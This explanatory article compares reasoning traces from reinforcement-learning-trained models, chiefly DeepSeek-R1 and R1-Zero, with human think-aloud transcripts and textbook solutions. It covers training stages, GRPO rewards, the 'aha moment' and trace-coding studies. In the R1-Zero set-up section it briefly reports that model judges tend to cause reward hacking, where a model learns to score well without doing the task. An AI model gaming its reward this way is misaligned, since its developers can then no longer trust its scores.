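# How reasoning traces learned by reinforcement learning differ from human-written reasoning

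## Reasoning traces, how they are trained, and the human records to compare them with

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have released models that write at length before they answer. Given a mathematics problem, such a model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes abandons the approach and goes back. The text it writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought.

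Much of the text in reasoning traces resembles a person thinking aloud, including phrases like "wait" and "let me check". But a trace can also check one easy step several times, switch from English to Chinese halfway through a line, or become impossible to follow. How far traces depart from human reasoning depends on what the model had to learn from. It also depends on which human text they are compared with, because people record their reasoning in very different ways, and usually after they have finished it.

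### What each stage of training can teach

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust a model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but has had no training in answering questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the pretraining text for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model. The text came to 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, from web pages and e-books, and included a good deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The text that a recent base model learns from is therefore only roughly "human text".

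Pretraining can give a model every style of reasoning that people publish, from proofs to forum arguments, in roughly the proportions in which they publish it. Those proportions may matter a good deal, because most training text shows the outcome of a decision but not the process behind it, as Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. To test whether showing the process helps, they trained two small models from scratch on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model was trained only on clean solutions. The other was trained on records of simple search programs at work, including dead ends, and only about 57 percent of those records reached the target. The model trained on search records solved 51 percent of new problems, compared with 26 percent for the model trained on clean solutions. The records came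 from programs, not people, so the experiment has no bearing on tone, but it does suggest that a model trained only on finished solutions lacks examples of how to leave a dead end.

DeepSeek's own account differs somewhat. *DeepSeek-R1* infers that the base model had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" because the pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code. The two positions are compatible, since even if only one token in a thousand came from text that shows somebody working through a problem, 14.8 trillion tokens would include almost 15 billion such tokens.

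Mid-training, a newer stage, comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers usually still train the model to predict the next token, but on selected data heavy in mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens and is meant to instill habits that reinforcement learning will later amplify: verification, backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point) and splitting a problem into subgoals. As evidence, the guide cites the OctoThinker project, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen models, whose mid-training was dense in reasoning, but failed on Meta's Llama models, which lacked such a stage.

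Comparisons between commercial models are hard to interpret because outsiders do not know what went into each model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models on synthetic arithmetic puzzles and controlling the data at every stage. With the same total computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest puzzles. This result concerns ability, whereas the style of a trace depends on the content of the mid-training data, which can include reasoning written for the purpose. For example, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a version of mid-training that teaches a model to reason within augmented pretraining documents. A model may therefore pick up phrases such as "let me check"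 well before it is rewarded for correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning shapes the voice of a reasoning trace most directly. Developers collect prompts paired with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. If people wrote those responses, the model learns to explain as people do. The drawback is that human answers often leave out explicit reflection and checking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for first building DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

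DeepSeek brought back fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1 to make its traces pleasant to read. It took traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the output. This produced the cold-start data, a few thousand readable examples for R1 to imitate before its own reinforcement learning began. One effect is that R1 uses "I" more often, while R1-Zero tends to use "we" or no personal pronoun. DeepSeek called the motive "primarily product-driven", since users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and conceded that the style may create unwarranted trust.

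### Rewarding the answer

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying examples. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's mathematics training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A separate format reward depended only on whether the trace was between the required markers.

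To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as did Zhang and colleagues. For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and gives every answer an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. When a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct answer gets √((1 − p)/p), so rarer successes have a larger effect on training. A single success among 16 attempts gets about +3.87. A group in which every answer is right,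 or every answer is wrong, gives no signal, because every reward equals the mean.

GRPO then applies the same number to every token of the answer, including the trace, so it can't separate the tokens that helped produce that answer from those that didn't. If the correct answer in the example contains an excellent step, a false start, and two words of Chinese in an English sentence, training reinforces all three with the same +1.73. If a wrong answer was sound until a slip in the last line, training makes the sound steps less likely along with the slip. Over thousands of questions, much of this evens out, and tokens that regularly appear in correct answers become more likely relative to the others.

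Most versions of this training include a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but did not permanently keep the model close to its starting point, which was learned from human text.

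The training calculation does not measure how a trace sounds. A phrase becomes more common if it appears more often in traces with right answers than in those with wrong ones, whether or not it helped. The model can only be rewarded for text it produces, so the earlier training stages determine what text reinforcement learning can select from.

Developers also run the training stages in loops, which makes it hard to attribute any feature of a finished model's traces to one stage. DeepSeek-R1's training began with cold-start fine-tuning that drew on R1-Zero's traces, followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned the original base model on the whole collection and finished with another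 round of reinforcement learning. Given this history, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the human-like patterns in R1's traces may come largely from curated data and don't necessarily show that the model rediscovered human ways of reasoning by itself. The warning seems right, since both the presence of tidy first-person traces and the absence of messy ones are partly evidence of DeepSeek's editing.

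### Raw traces and summaries

When OpenAI released o1, the model that first drew wide attention to training reasoning with reinforcement learning, it kept the traces hidden. DeepSeek made R1's traces public, and Alibaba and OpenAI later did the same for Qwen3 and gpt-oss, as Marjanović and colleagues note. Many commercial products display a summary that a model writes from the raw trace, so many people who believe they have read a model's reasoning have read only a summary.

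A summary of a reasoning trace can describe the steps accurately and still be useless as evidence of style. DeepSeek's paper includes a prompt for turning a trace into a readable solution, with instructions to keep the key steps, be concise and avoid colloquial language. DeepSeek used the prompt to prepare training examples, not to show summaries to users, but any summarizer with similar instructions would also remove the trace's hesitations, repetitions and stray foreign words. Research on how traces differ from human prose therefore relies mainly on models with open traces, or on work by developers who can see their own models' traces.

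### What "human-written reasoning" can mean

Human records of reasoning vary just as much. Most readers think of a polished solution or proof, because that is what textbooks and journals print. Its writer already knows the answer and arranges the steps to convince a reader, seldom in the order they came. Professionals do something similar when they talk about their work. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) write in *The Think Aloud Method* that architects explaining how they design a building may describe the formal methods they learned in training, even though their real practice deviates from them.

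Training on this finished kind of text appears to affect what models write. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate chemistry students talking through a problem. It tended to produce smooth expert solutions, which the researchers tentatively attributed to training data full of such solutions.

Step-by-step solutions written for training sets are more detailed than textbook solutions. The best known collection is GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which contains 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. People wrote both the problems and the solutions, and were asked to explain as much of their work as possible in whatever style came naturally. A GSM8K solution spells out arithmetic that a textbook would skip, but its writer had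 also written the problem and had little reason to record mistakes made along the way.

Private notes are closer to work in progress. Drawing on earlier experiments on how people describe things, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people writing for their own later use are brief and include many references only they understand, whereas writing for someone else takes extra effort to find wording that person can follow. Unreadable passages in a mathematician's notebook are therefore not unusual, but few notebooks are put online. Forum discussions are online, and they can preserve a wrong attempt, an objection and a correction. The attempt and the objection often come from different people, though, so a single writer's change of mind may still be hard to find.

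The think-aloud protocol, a transcript of a person saying their thoughts while solving a problem, is the human record meant to capture the search itself. Psychologists have used it since at least the 1930s, and Adriaan de Groot made it famous in the 1940s with a study of chess players. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later drew on such transcripts for the General Problem Solver, an early attempt to write human problem solving as a computer program.

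Much of the theory behind the think-aloud method comes from Simon and K. Anders Ericsson. Their 1980 article distinguished speaking during a task from reporting on it afterward, when memory has faded and people start to infer what they must have been thinking. It also described three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first have to put a thought into words, such as a mental image. At Level 3, they also have to select certain thoughts, infer reasons, or explain. Textbook proofs and GSM8K solutions resemble Level 3, while think-aloud studies aim for Levels 1 and 2.

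The distinction between thinking aloud and explaining matters because explaining changes the thinking. According to *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), people who have to make themselves understood adopt more orderly strategies and correct their sentences as they go. In a proper think-aloud study, participants focus on the task and say their thoughts as they occur, without trying to explain them. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head might say "carry the 2", then "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". A reader who does the multiplication can recognize 144 and 720 as the two partial products, but the fragments don't explain the calculation.

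Thinking aloud might change the thinking it is meant to reveal. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarizes a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that plain thinking aloud did not alter performance, whereas asking for explanations tended to improve it. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest single test. It compared 640 people who thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, with 60 who did not have to. Those who thought aloud took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. They also solved slightly fewer problems, 49 percent against 53, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups.

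The larger weakness of think-aloud transcripts is that people can keep thinking without speaking. Ericsson and Simon considered the transcripts a relatively incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a solution. In the Game of 24 study, software prompted participants whenever they fell quiet, but Wurgaft and colleagues still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. A think-aloud transcript is the nearest human counterpart to a reasoning trace, but it is spoken and incomplete.

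### One problem, two records

A small example makes the contrast plain. A father, a mother and their son have ages that add up to 80. The parents are the same age, and each is twice as old as the son. How old is the son? A textbook might answer as follows (the wording is invented, as an illustration):

> Let s be the son's age. Each parent is then 2s years old, so 2s + 2s + s = 80. Hence 5s = 80, and s = 16.

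van Someren and colleagues print the real transcripts of two psychology students at work on this problem. One of them set up equations and was done in 21 short lines, though even that transcript includes the remark "well, that sounds complicated". The other student took 42 lines. This student guessed that the father was 30 and the son 20, then threw the guess out because "if you are 30, you cannot have a son of 20". Next came 35 with 17, then 36 with 18, then a loss of bearings ("where am I?") and a digression about the ages of the student's own parents. Toward the end the student made both parents 33, subtracted 66 from 80 and got 24. That looked impossible. A moment later came the repair, "no, wait, the son is 14", and from there it was a short step to 32, 32 and 16.

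A reader who knew only the textbook version would find the second transcript bizarre, and people react in much the same way when they first read a model's trace. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce what DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. The model reaches the correct total, three bolts, within a few lines, then returns to the phrase "half that much" three times, with a "wait", a "hold on" and an "alternatively", before settling on three again. Its answer to the user is a neat solution in three numbered steps with no sign of the detours. The trace looks strange next to that solution but fairly ordinary next to the student's 42 lines. The one difference is that the student turned back because a number had come out wrong, while the model kept rechecking an interpretation that had been right from the start.

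## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a model trained without human worked solutions

R1-Zero is better evidence than R1 of what reinforcement learning does by itself, because DeepSeek edited R1's traces too heavily but gave R1-Zero no example traces before its reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek first described the experiment in a January 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that September. The researchers skipped human examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model tries, and that a model trained to copy people could do no better than its examples.

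### The set-up

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It gave the model questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. For programming questions, software ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for the right format, and it did not use a second language model to judge the reasoning. DeepSeek had found that using such judges tends to cause reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

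At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in total. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. Training took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

DeepSeek placed a short, human-written template before every question. The template described a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers the user, and it specified the markers that should enclose the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately did not tell the model to reflect, check its work or try a second approach, and gave no other advice on strategy, so that it could observe what developed.

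Even so, the template affected more than the format of the output. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models mathematics questions with no template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the most likely to continue the text instead of answering the question, and it answered much more reliably with the template. The template's wording may also matter. A base model continues a document in keeping with how it began, so a mention of thinking "in the mind" could favor informal, exploratory text over textbook-style prose. Training with differently worded templates would test this.

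The method also needed a base model that could already solve some of the problems, since the model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong in all 16 attempts. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, stressed this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 15.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, it has about a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a low average can still have plenty to learn from. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, AIME accuracy reached only 47.0 percent after more than 10,000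 steps.

### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero had no human worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, but its base model's pretraining data included many, along with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may have indirectly gained knowledge from other models through those answers, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

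The model-written answers mentioned in the supplement differ from the long reasoning traces of a model like o1. The web pages in the base model's data are unlikely to have contained many such traces, because the data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI then kept o1's raw traces hidden. But the pages could easily have contained step-by-step explanations from ordinary chatbots. Those explanations, as well as human writing, may have influenced R1-Zero's style.

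Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's training method probably works well enough without such copying.

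### Higher scores and longer traces

During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. (The figure in the January preprint was 71.0 percent.) Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy improved most on the hardest level, from about 55 to 90 percent. On the three easiest levels, it soon reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there.

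During training, the traces grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward depended on length. The count of words associated with second thoughts also rose 5- to 7-fold. DeepSeek counted ten such words, drawn from the suggestions of three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check".

Longer traces alone could explain that increase. If DeepSeek counted the words per trace, a trace five to seven times longer would contain five to seven times as many of them without being any more reflective. A rate per thousand tokens would be more informative. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in all kinds of prose and often have nothing to do with checking. Still, the later traces do contain far more of these words than the early ones.

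The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses alone would not easily produce this pattern. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek uses the phrase "aha moment" both for a passage in a single trace and for the sudden increase in "wait" during training. The passage comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was working on this problem: if a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

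√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will reevaluate the problem step by step, and starts again from the original equation.

Care was needed at this point because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. The four roots of the new equation add up to zero, since it has no x³ term, and a hasty solver might give zero as the answer. But the original equation has only one real solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. When a is 3, for example, the solution is 1. The passage DeepSeek printed doesn't show whether the model accounted for this. The words of the interruption resemble those of a person who has just had an insight, but the model then squares both sides exactly as before, and it raises the possibility of squaring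 them again just as the excerpt ends.

The increase in "wait" may partly reflect a change in the length limit. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut off any attempt that reached 32,768 tokens. It then raised the limit to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues report that both accuracy and trace length jumped at that step. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, explains that a truncated attempt earns no reward even if its reasoning is valid. If other attempts in the group succeed, GRPO then makes every token of the truncated one less likely. Traces that keep going back over their work are the most likely to reach the limit, so the old limit probably suppressed some of the behavior that DeepSeek was counting. Doubling it would have removed much of that effect at once.

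The sharp rise is therefore poor evidence of a sudden, spontaneous improvement in the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in trace length to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That claim is too strong for the last 2,200 steps, because the new limit was an external modification. But the new limit can't explain the whole pattern. The model was already using "wait" occasionally under the old limit, and its traces had been lengthening since early in training. DeepSeek also dates the spikes to after step 8,000, which may be slightly before the change. And although a higher limit makes longer traces possible, they had to succeed often enough to earn rewards for the model to keep producing them. One way to separate the effects would be to continue training from step 8,200 twice, once with each limit, and compare how often "wait" appears.

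Work on other models suggests that checking and the "wait, wait" tone do not always occur together. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one replication in which a model developed complex self-correction without the human-sounding exclamations, and another in which reflection appeared at the very start of training. Liu and colleagues also found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base itself, so these words did not have to come from reinforcement learning.

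It is also unclear how much these moments help. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined changes of approach partway through traces, both in its own training runs and in other reasoning models. These changes were rare, and traces containing them were generally less accurate. The study counted a change as an "aha moment" only if it also improved performance, and hardly any did. Models may change course mainly when a solution is already going badly, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing course is harmful. Still, dramatic reversals seem unlikely to account for much of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

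### Making the traces readable

R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues linked the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The final response didn't help readers much either, because it contained only the answer.

DeepSeek dealt with this in R1's cold-start data, which consisted of R1-Zero traces rewritten in a conversational style. Software first removed traces that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces, and a language model used those as examples for rewriting others. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, also polished the wording and was instructed to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

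DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that began by making sense of the problem and then included reflection and verification. The self-checking in R1's traces therefore has at least two sources, the training of R1-Zero and DeepSeek's decision to favor examples that contained self-checking.

The larger collection DeepSeek used for R1's later fine-tuning has a similar voice. One of its mathematics traces opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". After deriving a compact formula, the trace continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and confirms each step. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and reasoning that started from what the user might need.

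DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw traces might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", which rewriting could lose. Guo and colleagues' scores at each stage roughly indicate how much was lost. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response over a competitor's. All figures are percentages.

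| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
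| R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning and general use | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The first readable version was far weaker at mathematics than R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the cold-start set. After further training, the finished R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Making the model readable might have reduced its accuracy, but these scores can't establish that, because the two models' training differed in many other ways. For example, R1's first round of reinforcement learning kept the limit of 32,768 tokens, while R1-Zero finished its training with twice that limit.

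### A reward for staying in one language

Readable examples were not enough to keep R1's traces in one language, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the target language is English and 950 of a trace's 1,000 words are English, the language reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. GRPO can magnify differences in the language reward that are small beside the full point for a correct answer. Suppose all four attempts in a group are correct and properly formatted, but three are entirely in English and one is only 80 percent English. Correctness alone would give no training signal. The language reward leaves the mixed attempt 0.2 below the others, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives it an advantage of about −1.73. A single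 wrong answer among three right ones would get the same advantage if only correctness counted.

The language reward measures only how much of a trace is in the target language, which is one aspect of legibility. When the target is English, a muddled trace written entirely in English scores higher than a clear one that uses a Chinese technical term.

DeepSeek tested the reward by running reinforcement learning with and without it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had learned from the same cold-start data as R1. The traces gradually mixed languages more without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Performance on the mathematics benchmark was about the same either way, while the coding score was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

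This ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it does) shows that mixed language can return even after a model has learned from readable examples. It is weaker evidence about whether mixing helps a model reason, because the effect on coding was slight and DeepSeek tested only one small model, which had already learned to write in DeepSeek's preferred style.

### Whose voice it is

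*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's vivid, conversational reasoning patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and denies that they show the model has acquired human-like intelligence. According to Scientific American, referees' comments led the team to describe the model in less human terms, though the published paper kept the "aha moment" and called it a sign of "self-evolution". The phrase "an aha moment I can flag here" is not typical of R1-Zero, which tended to avoid "I". Kambhampati still considers R1-Zero's output overly anthropomorphized. Its training rewarded dead ends along with useful steps whenever the final answer was right, and Kambhampati told Science News that it is "strange" to conclude from such training that the model learned something about the process.

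## Traces beside people thinking aloud: length, order, backtracking and checking

R1-Zero's "aha moment" resembled human insight mainly in its wording. Researchers have also tested whether traces are organized like human problem solving by dividing them into stages, labeling each sentence, and comparing their length with the time people take. Most of these studies measured the models much more closely than the people. Some used no human transcripts and compared traces only with a theory of how people solve problems.

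### The order of events in a trace

Marjanović and colleagues read many of DeepSeek-R1's traces and identified four stages in them. The model first defines the problem, usually ending by stating what it needs to find. It then makes a first full attempt, splitting the problem into parts and reaching an interim answer. Next, it reconsiders in rounds, often starting with "wait" or "alternatively", and checks its answer or tries another reading of the problem. Finally, it commits to an answer.

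GPT-4o labeled 400 traces with these stages, 100 for each of four kinds of task, and the researchers inspected its labels. R1's problem definition and final decision were each about the same length across tasks, so traces differed in length mainly because of the reconsideration. The first attempt was usually the longest round. Later rounds tended to get shorter, with an occasional long one when the model tried a new approach. In the short rounds, it either dropped a new idea partway or went back over a point it had already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

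One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treats the three friends as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, because it counts only arrangements with Pierre in the middle of the three. A person could easily make that mistake. But in the thirteenth round R1 gets 240 again without resolving which answer is correct, and by the twentieth it has a third answer, 480.

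Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by the share of five-word sequences that recur within a trace. Traces for harder mathematics problems had a higher share and a smaller variety of words. Some of the increase in repetition may be due to length, since harder problems tend to produce longer traces, which have more chances to repeat a phrase.

The researchers also compared R1's stages with an account of human reasoning from the psychological literature. People often start with a quick guess based on a similar problem, which R1 rarely does. People may plan before they calculate, whereas R1 plans as it goes. R1 also often expresses confidence in a point and then reconsiders it, so its stated confidence seems a poor guide to what it will do next. However, the account of human reasoning is an idealized sequence, and real transcripts can be messier. For example, the slower student in the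 age problem described earlier tried one pair of numbers after another without an obvious plan.

The mathematics education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed a scheme for coding transcripts in the 1980s, using hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud about unfamiliar problems. It divides each person's work into episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. A later category, monitoring, covers remarks about how the work is going.

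Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, first applied Schoenfeld's scheme to R1. Trained annotators labeled all 3,087 sentences in its answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Planning often led to implementing, and exploring often led to new analysis. The researchers saw "a strong alignment with human behaviors" in these transitions, but they labeled no human solutions. Their study shows that the categories can describe a trace, but not whether people move between them in the same proportions.

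A much larger study by the same group, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap. It covers 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labeled the sentences, after its labels matched those of human annotators on 86 percent of 7,067 test sentences. In the reasoning models' traces, reading, analysis and planning were most common early, calculation peaked in the middle, and checking increased toward the end.

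The study better shows how traces differ from finished solutions. Exploring made up 9.2 percent of R1's tokens and verifying 10.2 percent, compared with 2.6 and 4.8 percent for GPT-4o, a chat model that answers directly. R1 also averaged 9,250 tokens per problem against GPT-4o's 690, so it used about 940 tokens for verifying and GPT-4o about 33. In traces, verifying often led back to exploring, whereas direct answers mostly continued straight to the result. The trace of o1-mini was hidden, and exploring made up less than 1 percent of its visible answer.

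### People and models on the same problems

For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 problems that needed no expert knowledge: ten mathematical story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended case analyses. In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person. They collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people recruited online, and 450 traces from 15 open models, one per model for each problem. A separate set of about 192,000 traces comes only from models.

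The coding scheme has 28 elements, including verification, backtracking and awareness of one's own limits. GPT-4.1 scored every element in every transcript as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Its instructions came out of several rounds of revision on pilot transcripts that two people had also scored. Longer transcripts contain more elements, and the models' were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326, so the researchers adjusted each score:

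adjusted score = score × log(368) ÷ log(number of words)

Here 368 is the median length, in words, of all the transcripts. The correction is small. For an element that is fully present, a 475-word model trace scores 1.92 instead of 2, and a 326-word human transcript scores 2.04.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and the models had higher adjusted scores on 25 of the 28. Orderly step-by-step progress scored 67 percent higher in models. People scored higher on awareness of their own limits and of the situation they were in. The researchers note that people leave well-practiced steps unspoken, which could explain part of the models' higher scores on the other elements.

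The scores for checking and backtracking look different once correct and incorrect answers are separated:

| Average adjusted score (0 to 2) | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Overall, models scored higher on both checking and backtracking. But GPT-4.1, which also judged the answers, marked only 38 percent of the human answers correct, while the averages imply that roughly four in five model answers were correct. The overall comparison is therefore largely between incorrect human answers and correct model answers. Among incorrect answers alone, people checked and backtracked more than models did. This result is tentative because it rests on only about 90 incorrect model traces and mixes three kinds of problem.

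The kind of problem affected models more than people. From story problems to case analyses, the verification score fell by 0.76 in models but only 0.16 in people, and backtracking fell by 0.17 in models and hardly at all in people. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recompute. This is plausible, though the study did not compare models before and after such training. People also checked less than models on story problems, so their score had less room to fall.

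When people got a problem wrong, their transcripts often became disjointed, while the models' mistaken reasoning usually stayed fluent. The human score for logical coherence was 1.81 for correct answers and 1.02 for incorrect ones, but the models' score fell only from 1.94 to about 1.77. People who answered incorrectly also talked more about their own limits, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems".

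In the larger collection, models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, in 36 percent of traces on algorithmic problems and 45 percent on diagnosis problems. Successful traces were more likely to begin by picking out the relevant features of the problem. On the 30 shared problems, the sequences most closely linked to success in people and in models had five of their seven elements in common, perhaps because the problems require certain steps of anyone who solves them.

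The 15 models in the human comparison did not include DeepSeek-R1, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. At least nine had learned to reason by imitating R1's output, or were built on a model that had. Because the comparison mixes imitation and reinforcement learning, it can't show which of them produced a given difference from people.

### Trace length and human effort

Comparing lengths avoids the problem of coding, since a program can count tokens and a clock can time people. Marjanović and colleagues began with garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward a wrong interpretation. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", most people at first think the secretary typed the memo. The researchers gave 114 such sentences to R1, each paired with a reordered version that removes the confusion, and asked a question about the meaning.

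R1 usually wrote 200 to 300 more tokens about the garden-path version than about the easier one. Its traces were also longer on items that people got wrong more often in an earlier experiment, where they had five seconds to answer. The rank correlation between trace length and human accuracy was −0.54 for garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the easier versions. This match is more interesting than it would be for arithmetic because R1's training didn't explicitly target this kind of difficulty.

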